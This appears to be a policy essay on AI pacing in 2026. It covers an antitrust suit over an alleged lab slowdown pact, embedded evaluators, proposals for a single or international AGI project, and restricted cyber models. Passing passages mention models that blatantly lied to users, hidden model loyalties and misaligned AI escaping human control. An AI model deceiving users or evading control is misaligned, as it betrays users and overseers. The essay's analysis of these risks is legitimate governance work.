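Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the Northern District of California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

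The plaintiffs want an injunction against the agreement and treble damages, or three times the loss they can prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jury valued the missing improvements at $1 a month for each of 50 million subscribers. A year of slower progress would then cost subscribers $600 million, and the labs would owe $1.8 billion.

The plaintiffs object to letting competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't claim that the labs invented their safety fears. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies control how safe it is.

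The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, his rivals' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane confirmed the deal three days later. They also argue that the labs knew they were taking a legal risk, citing Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one.

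These statements show that the leaders of four companies liked the idea of pacing, and that three of the companies were talking to each other. They don't show that anyone promised to slow down by a particular amount or for a particular time. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei's rivals endorsed "variations" of his proposal. Musk's variation left research running at full speed, although Amodei had proposed slowing it. Lehane's talks appear to have been about cooperating on safety rather than slowing development, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

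Amodei's request for a waiver is ambiguous too. It could mean that he knew he was making an illegal agreement, or that he hadn't made one and wanted permission first.

A court can infer an agreement from how companies behave, but since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an agreement and not merely similar behaviour. Similar behaviour has an innocent explanation in this case, because OpenAI and Anthropic each had security incidents that gave them their own reasons to pause. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed internal tests.

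The plaintiffs would also struggle to show that they had lost much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, and newer versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The plaintiffs' best chance is probably to defeat the labs' first motion to dismiss, because they could then demand internal records of the talks. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026.

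### What the existing exceptions cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research partnerships some protection. Courts have to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the authorities in time owe only the actual loss if they lose a case. In the invented example, that would be $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. Labs could develop a new alignment method together under the act. But it generally doesn't protect an agreement to limit the partners' other research, and most versions of a slowdown would limit that research.

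Companies used to be able to consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors as well, which described "safety zones" where the authorities wouldn't normally object. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the outgoing Biden administration withdrew these guidelines in December 2024. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for ideas for a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't published one by July.

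The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much anyway. Their general safety zone covered collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%, and one proposal for the new guidelines would allow 25% for joint research. A slowdown would have to include most of the leading labs to affect the race much, and their combined share would be far above either limit.

An official policy from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls it a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but says it doesn't necessarily settle whether labs can coordinate their pace or release dates. Labs can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern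 "would get a meeting". But a favourable answer wouldn't stop private customers from suing.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver could help because the threat of treble damages can scare lawyers away from useful discussions as well as harmful ones. Without one, a lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in its training method might hesitate to tell its rivals how long to stop using that method.

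In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion has support in both parties. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under President Trump, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones.

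A safety agreement could do this in several ways. AI Central notes that a company that helps decide how safe models must be gains some influence over when its competitors can release theirs. Il Foglio sees Amodei's wish to make evaluators compulsory as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic has already accepted this burden and would gain an advantage if everyone had to bear it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the burden would fall hardest on new companies, although lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California does.

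The labs would also save money. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so most of the bill probably went on research. If the same split held in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, cutting the rest by a quarter would have saved about $1.8 billion in three months. Making the cut together could let labs save this money without falling behind, as a lab might if it cut alone. Ordinary cartels profit in a similar way. This is a good reason not to let the labs set the terms themselves, though it doesn't mean that the danger is imaginary.

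Kanter and Lehane may be right that the labs don't need a waiver for what they are doing now. But sharing information about threats is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, and requests for permission to do each have been confused. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is far more than a waiver for conversations.

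Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower measure in Congress that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to pass an exemption as part of the annual defence bill. The Banks–Schiff proposal would help a lab warn others about an escaped model, but it wouldn't let labs agree to delay their next models.

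The argument was still going on in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. No waiver for pacing appears to have been in force by early December.

### Six pairs or 190

Whatever the law permits, each lab in a slowdown needs some assurance that the others are keeping to it. If n labs all check one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from four labs to twenty raises the number of pairs from six to 190. The chance that at least one lab cheats also rises with the number of labs. The last column of the table assumes that each lab independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise.

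| Labs in the agreement | Pairs to verify | Chance that every lab complies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | 81% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% |
| 20 | 190 | 36% |

This is one of the better arguments for having few labs, but labs don't have to check each other directly. An evaluator they all trust would need only four sets of access for four labs and twenty for twenty. The difficulty would then grow in proportion to the number of labs instead of nearly with its square, which removes much of the advantage of a small group. The chance of cheating is harder to reduce, though a good evaluator might deter some.

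A shared evaluator also helps with the antitrust problem. It can confirm that a rival has kept its promise without revealing the rival's plans, so the labs have less reason to talk to each other. Each lab can invite evaluators without making an agreement with its competitors. But an evaluator that carried secrets between labs could help them collude, so it would have to keep its work at each lab separate.

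### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

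METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted for its investigation of the July breach, which let OpenAI remove almost any non-public information. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers published, so the terms may have improved late in the negotiations.

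Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR keeps this team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will try to share those details when they matter, but Anthropic still decides when they do. An evaluator checking a limit on training runs might need this information.

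Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a strong reason not to upset its client, regardless of any independence terms in its contract.

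OpenAI has also let evaluators in, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded in early December that neither company had given the full employee-like access it had promised. He thinks this is because the labs have intellectual property to hide, which makes access expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company. Anthropic's agreement with METR still goes well beyond a visit of a few days after an accident.

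### Labs and countries outside the pact

Counting pairs leaves out everyone who hasn't signed. The four companies in the lawsuit together had about 5.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the AI compute running worldwide. Most of the rest did other work, but Meta's lab alone had another million. Chinese labs haven't signed either, and a slowdown gives all the non-signers a chance to catch up.

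How much time the signatories gain depends on their lead over the nearest outsider. Suppose that the outsider is L months behind and keeps going at full speed, while the signatories slow to a fraction r of their normal speed. The outsider draws level after t months, where

t = L + rt, so t = L/(1 − r)

With a four-month lead, about the current gap between the best closed and open-weight models, signatories would lose their lead after eight months at half speed or 16 months at three-quarters speed. In both cases, they would by then have delayed their own progress by four months, because the outsider catches up when (1 − r)t = L. A milder slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the signatories can't gain more time than their original lead unless the outsider slows down too.

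Amodei wants an extra year or two, so on these assumptions his second step could provide only part of that time. The formula is too pessimistic if outsiders depend on copying the leaders, since they would then have less to copy. Alberto also thinks that China is too far behind to threaten the American lead. The formula could be too optimistic if a rival has a good method of its own.

This makes the third step important, but neither superpower welcomed it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wants to hold talks while continuing to restrict chip exports to China, which could slow Chinese labs whether or not they agree. But a government is less likely to sign a pact with a country that is trying to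 hold it back. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower stops racing because the leader shares technology with it, whereas export controls withhold technology.

Other countries would have no say, although a disaster could affect them. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, written about an earlier essay by Amodei, proposes that an international body with wider legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give more countries a say, but more countries would then have to be persuaded.

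### A speed limit set by law

Governments can slow reluctant American labs without a pact. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei himself called regulation of all US frontier labs "the most effective method of pacing", because it covers companies that won't cooperate. If Congress limited the pace of development, the labs wouldn't need to agree with each other, and Meta would have to comply too. American antitrust law also generally lets competitors lobby together for a new law, even one that would benefit them.

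However, the draft federal safety bill that Anthropic circulated in September left pacing out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, as saying that some of the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include pacing, compulsory embedded evaluators and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

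Under the speed limit described in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks. A model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so if only one lab waited 60 to 90 days, it could easily lose first place before the wait ended. A law would impose the same wait on its American rivals.

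Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company chose both the original date and the new one. The 14-day wait also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts. METR's staff could probably check how Anthropic applies both rules and publish what they find. Under a law, someone would have to do the same at every lab, including those that never wanted evaluators.

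## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

A legal speed limit would need inspectors at every American lab, but they would have only one place to inspect if the government merged those labs into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how such a merger would affect racing, power and information security in a Forethought research note published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025.

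"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" calls AI development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The government could centralise development by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American, because the paper expects no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. Strict rules for several labs don't count, although one reader replied that a government that decides who trains what, and when, has centralised development anyway.

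### The race with China

A merger would end commercial rivalry between American labs, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks regulation could also reduce that rivalry, in which case a merger would add less than it seems to.

The effect on China is harder to predict. The United States has less need to hurry when its lead is longer, so what matters is how a merger would change that lead:

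new lead = L + g − b − h

Here L is the present American lead, g is the time gained by pooling compute, b is the time lost to bureaucracy, and h is the time China gains by speeding up in response, all in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 4, g is 6, b is 3 and h is 5. The American lead falls from four months to two, and both countries reach AGI sooner than they would have without the project. If China didn't respond, the lead would grow to seven months.

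China could respond by merging its own labs. It could also try to slow the American project, and Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even a longer lead might go unused, because a president who had merged the labs to beat China would find it politically hard to pause just before superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable.

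### Power without rivals

Forethought's main objection is that the merged project could keep its best systems to itself, with no rival to check it. The project would also have closer ties to the government, since a president can follow one lab more closely than six.

A critic in the discussion of Forethought's note thought the loss of access hardly mattered, because people could wait a few more years for better AI. The critic saw totalitarianism as the real danger. Forethought replied that the two are connected, because totalitarianism becomes more likely if a small group has far more capable AI than everybody else, even for a short time.

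*AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a successful single project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gave its maker power over the rest of the world. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that separate projects may find it harder to coordinate on safety standards. Competition can also hide abuses because, as Forethought notes, a chief executive in a fierce race could more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal a model's secret loyalties.

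Lawmakers could restrict the project's right to make money, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. They could also require it to let outside companies sell access to its models. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough.

### Less to defend, more to steal

The theft of a model's weights can erase most of a country's lead at once. A twelve-month lead with a 50% chance of theft is worth about six months on average, slightly less than an eight-month lead with a 20% chance.

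One participant in Forethought's discussion argued that several projects are much easier to rob. If an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, and has to divide its effort between three separate ones, its chance against each might fall to 33%. Its chance of stealing at least one model would still be

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

Three labs would be as safe as the single project only if the chance of a theft at each were about 21%. This assumes that thefts are independent and that losing any of the models is equally bad. In practice, a flaw in software that all three labs use could expose them together, which would bring their combined risk closer to the risk at any one of them.

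The single project might also face a more determined attacker. If its importance raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 70%, it would be no safer than the three labs in the example. It could also have more employees than the labs it replaced. Forethought imagines three labs with 100 employees each becoming a government project with 1,000, any of whom could leak secrets or be a spy.

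The government could protect several labs instead. On a commonly used security scale, a lab at level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and *Against racing to AGI* put the leading companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. One of Forethought's researchers expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5. If that is right, security is a good reason not to have thirty labs but a weak reason to go from three to one.

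Forethought expects a merger to do more to protect model weights from criminals and smaller states than from China. China is among the most capable attackers, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to steal them.

### A verdict held loosely

Forethought tentatively prefers several projects because it thinks the danger of concentrated power outweighs the other considerations, but it lists seven ways this judgement could be wrong. For example, regulation might fail to control racing between separate labs, China might be unable to speed up, or someone might design a single project that shares its technology and resists a coup.

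Whether a merger is worthwhile depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of this risk but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by four percentage points. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the merger if they put the misalignment risk at 10%, because it would fall by only two points, but support it if they put the risk at 50%, because it would fall by ten.

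Some people think the argument is pointless because a single project is inevitable. Once AI can do AI research, one lab might pull so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate the world. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this. They could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more computation.

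If training compute quadruples each year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. A tenfold gap then amounts to

ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

or about eleven months. If automated research made progress several times faster, the same rule would force the leader to share after a few months or weeks. But every sale of weights would give thieves another place to look.

### More labs, more chances to fail

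The strongest reply in the discussion compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. If one misaligned system could destroy or disempower humanity before the aligned ones could stop it, people should draw as few balls as possible. If each draw has a 5% chance of being misaligned, one project has a 5% risk and six have a 26% risk, even if none of them is racing.

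However, a single project also draws again each time it trains a more capable model. Merging six labs removes five duplicate draws in each generation, but the total stays low only if the project also stops between generations, which a merger doesn't ensure.

More projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment, and Forethought considers a misaligned system with no powerful competitors worse than one surrounded by aligned systems. The disagreement is about whether one project's success helps everybody or one project's failure harms everybody. If each project independently has a 40% chance of building an aligned AGI, going from one project to two raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 40% to 64%, but lowers the chance that every project succeeds from 40% to 16%.

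| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| Chance that every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |

Having five projects is far better than having one if a lab that succeeds can show the others how, but far worse if a single failure is fatal. One of Forethought's researchers thinks the first, more hopeful view is right for now and for the next few years, but could become wrong once AI can design weapons that could end the world. That seems sensible, since failures so far have been serious but recoverable, and companies can learn from each other's.

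The hopeful view also requires labs to share what they learn. The critic who made the urn argument doubted that they would, because a working alignment method would be valuable intellectual property. The critic said labs had shared little safety research useful for products in the previous year, so competition had not started a race to the top. Several companies later released models that blatantly lied to users, who complained but kept using them.

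Forethought's researcher changed his view slightly in response to these points and had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. That view would support some mergers among the five largest labs, so it is not a general defence of competition.

Labs have since behaved somewhat better, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given embedded evaluators only incomplete access, which suggests that they copy each other's promises faster than they keep them.

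### Would a government project be slow?

Another participant thought Forethought had missed the main benefit of a merger, which was that it would massively slow progress. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a poor comparison because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began. Fusion power, by contrast, had many competing projects in the 1960s. According to this participant, governments then put most of their money into large tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine fuel with magnets, and progress became very slow.

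Others replied that fusion was hard, and that today's start-ups depend on magnets and electronics that nobody had in the 1960s. But around half of the newer companies reportedly use designs other than the tokamak, some of them decades old, and a central project could have tested more of these designs earlier. The example is some evidence that central funding narrows research, but it doesn't establish how much faster fusion would otherwise have advanced.

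If bureaucracy slowed a merged AI project, the world would have more time to prepare. A researcher at Forethought objected that bureaucracy slows useful work along with dangerous work and makes the project less competent. He would prefer a competent team that chose to spend time on safety. An accidental slowdown would also do little good if China kept going at full speed, because it would use up the lead that a deliberate pause requires.

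A merger would make competence depend far more on one appointment. One participant gave up on the idea of a government project because the Trump administration might appoint a leader who neither understood nor cared about the danger. Even if the first leader were good, the next president could appoint a bad one. Separate labs also depend on good government because they need regulation, but if the regulator is careless, several companies can still make their own decisions.

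### A project that only pre-trains

Forethought suggests a compromise in which one closely monitored project does the pre-training and safety testing, and private companies do most of the rest. In a fuller version, more than five companies would fine-tune the project's models for particular uses, build products and sell access. The project would not be allowed to do any of these things or spend its profits on lobbying. Only the project could increase the compute used for pre-training, so the companies could not race to scale it up.

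But companies could still race at the next stage, post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and gives modern models much of their skill. The large training run that OpenAI kept on hold in August 2026 was a reinforcement learning run, so a monopoly on pre-training alone would have left it in private hands. The government could limit how much compute companies use for post-training, but then it would have to inspect every company again.

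Enforcing even the ban on private pre-training would take more than counting chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million H100-days, as calculated earlier, so a company with 300,000 H100 equivalents for serving customers could complete one in about ten days by switching them to pre-training. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for, either from the company's records or from monitoring built into the data centre. This is probably feasible with half a dozen large companies, but it is the same problem governments face in regulating separate labs.

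The project itself would be harder to control. It would need to fine-tune some models to test them, and the proposal also lets it build AI agents for its own research, so it would have the most capable research agents before any customer did. A ban on selling products wouldn't prevent it from secretly using those agents for something else. The companies would also depend on one supplier, which could charge monopoly prices unless a regulator set them.

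The companies could act as a check if they received the weights, because they would have the skill and a commercial reason to look for hidden behaviour. But copying the weights to more than five companies would bring back the security problem. If the companies could only work with the model on the project's own computers, the weights would be safer, but the project could restrict what the companies saw.

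The compromise seems better than a project that controls everything, especially if an independent regulator has its own technical staff, but it would still rely on the government to restrain a project the government badly wants to succeed.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Other countries could help with that restraint. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States and its allies build AGI together, in a project modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought prefers this model to the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellite communications, would have mostly commercial uses. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have a real say over a few important decisions.

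Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names nine founding members. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries could join later, including China. Votes would follow equity, which the draft treaty divides like this:

| Who holds it | Share of equity |
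|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries in good standing (half divided equally, half by population) | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Ordinary questions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, what values to give it and which company should build it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, so any four of those eight could block a decision.

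The founders' consent matters because the United States could otherwise reach a two-thirds majority without any partner. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining votes were counted, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%. The draft treaty's voting rules include only the two-thirds vote, so a final version would need to restore the requirement for the founders' consent.

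The physical safeguards would make it harder to ignore the votes. Half of the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding government could use kill switches on all of it. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, perhaps using Shamir's secret sharing. For example, if the secret is the number 5, it can be hidden in the line y = 5 + 3x. One country gets the point (1, 8), another gets (2, 11) and a third gets (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 5, but a single point fits infinitely many lines and reveals nothing. Requiring more countries, such as six out of nine, takes a more complicated curve.

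This protects stored weights better than weights in use, because computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Forethought also doubts that the United States would let its allies switch off American data centres. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed all of theirs, the project would lose around nine months of growth at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. Destroying the chips could delay an American government that broke the agreement but probably couldn't stop it.

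Members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which OpenAI could have reached in about 17 days with all the compute it had at the end of 2025. A member could exceed the limit only with permission and oversight to ensure that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. In a companion proposal, Forethought suggests mainly restricting the ability to automate AI research and letting companies keep developing useful skills such as forecasting, if the two can be technically separated.

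The United States could gain a secure supply of chips, foreign talent and help with the cost from a joint project. The Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the United States went ahead alone. Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, provided they didn't start a rival project or attack the members. This offer gives China more reason to hold back than an American project would, although China would still have to trust a body in which its main rival held most of the votes.

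Forethought tentatively favoured the plan over a purely American project or private development, but its author has since become more hesitant. He now thinks that AI improving its own software may accelerate progress less dramatically than he feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for giving anyone a monopoly.

### Whether a state should race at all

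Many supporters of a single project want it so that the United States can win the race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing isn't in any state's own interest. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, shown here for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

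Racing gives a country a better outcome whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a value of 2 is too high for a two-sided race, because such a race increases the risks of misaligned AI, misuse and nuclear war. They lower it to 1, which is still better than the 0 a country gets if it doesn't race and its rival does. Their case against racing therefore depends on one country's choice affecting the other's.

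Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, but would otherwise race with probability q. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − q) to the United States. This is better than racing when q is below one third if a two-sided race is worth 2, and when q is below two thirds if it is worth 1. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the thresholds aren't estimates. But they show why a highly visible American project could be self-defeating, because it would make China more likely to race. The more dangerous a two-sided race is, the more the United States gains by avoiding it.

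Winning the race may also bring a smaller advantage than supporters expect. A slightly better AI might not let one country dominate another, especially if the other has nuclear weapons. The winner might need to be fifteen generations ahead to do that, while current leads are closer to four months. A rival that feared domination could steal the weights or attack the data centres before the leader got that far.

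Speed also makes safety research less useful. If labs move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are little use to a country that won't stop when a model fails them. These problems are a strong argument against merging the labs to win a race and a weaker one against merging them to make a pause possible, though voters and politicians may find winning a race easier to support.

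In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations more stable, because the risk of miscalculation comes largely from a long period in which nobody knows what capabilities their rivals have. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development already encourages corner-cutting. Kreps's argument also depends on the uncertainty ending once AGI arrives, but a secretive government project could prolong it.

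Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would discourage racing through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence is unlikely to work if a country fears losing its sovereignty more than destruction. Cooperation has a better chance, but an agreement would need a way to verify what each side was training.

### Washington in late 2026

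In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The main federal initiatives of late 2026 were more modest. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates policy. It is not an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its charter covers how agencies learn about AI incidents and how the government could respond with its existing powers.

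The force's purpose does resemble that of a race project. Its head, Jay Clayton, also the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Trump said in late September he didn't want to work with China's president on governing AI. A government with these views might find a merger attractive if China seemed about to overtake the US, but it might equally decide that competition between labs was serving it well.

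The labs asked for stronger government powers but not for a merger. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, while Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. In early December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reported that Amodei's first essay had led to no new laws in eleven weeks.

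Some writers want to go further and nationalize AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already argued that people demand central control of every major new technology, usually in the name of safety or jobs.

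Part-ownership is closer to what the federal government has been doing. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the government held stakes in 41 companies by December, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Sam Altman had earlier suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity.

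If the government took only a small stake in each lab, the labs would stay separate and keep competing. A government with 5% of every lab would care less about which one won and might be readier to slow them all down, but it would also profit when they grew. Tad DeHaven of the free-market Cato Institute objects that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in the teams. Owning equal shares in all the labs would give the government little reason to favour one over another, but it would have a reason to protect them all from newcomers.

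## Restricted models and the risk of power in few hands

A government can own shares in a lab without being able to use the lab's best model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged a new model too good at breaking into computers to sell to everyone without limits, and each chose who could use the model's full abilities. They had good safety reasons, but a company that makes this choice gains power over everybody it refuses. If AI becomes much more capable, a few people with exclusive access to it might be able to take over a country.

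### Who got Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model at the time. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was worried about unprecedented cybersecurity risks and a rise in large AI-driven attacks. A model that understands complicated software well enough to repair it can also find ways to break it. Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

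Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to it and $125 per million it produced, although Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover these charges. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

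By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, if they met its security requirements. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually, so the 200 or so with access were a tiny minority.

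The restriction gave defenders time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who study conflict between advanced AI systems, explain why attackers have the advantage when neither side has searched for long. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that they found the same flaw and the defender is safe. If the defender has fixed 95 of the flaws, an attacker who finds ten at random has a 58% chance of finding only fixed ones. If the defender has fixed 99, that chance rises to 90%. A head start is therefore most useful to defenders who can fix nearly everything before it ends. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

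The head start was also worth money. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners, sell security products and could improve them with a model that smaller competitors couldn't buy. JPMorganChase could search its systems for flaws before most other banks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are suppliers to Anthropic and investors in it, were also among the first to benefit.

In April, the safety argument was still stronger than the competition objection. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer, including customers of companies outside the project. That objection is more serious when a partner keeps the benefit to itself, and it grows stronger the longer the restriction lasts.

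Competitors also limited the partners' advantage. Dataconomy (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Glasswing began, and that by the end of April it planned to offer the model's successor to more organisations than Anthropic had. A company that Anthropic had turned away could therefore apply to OpenAI, though OpenAI's models may not have been as good.

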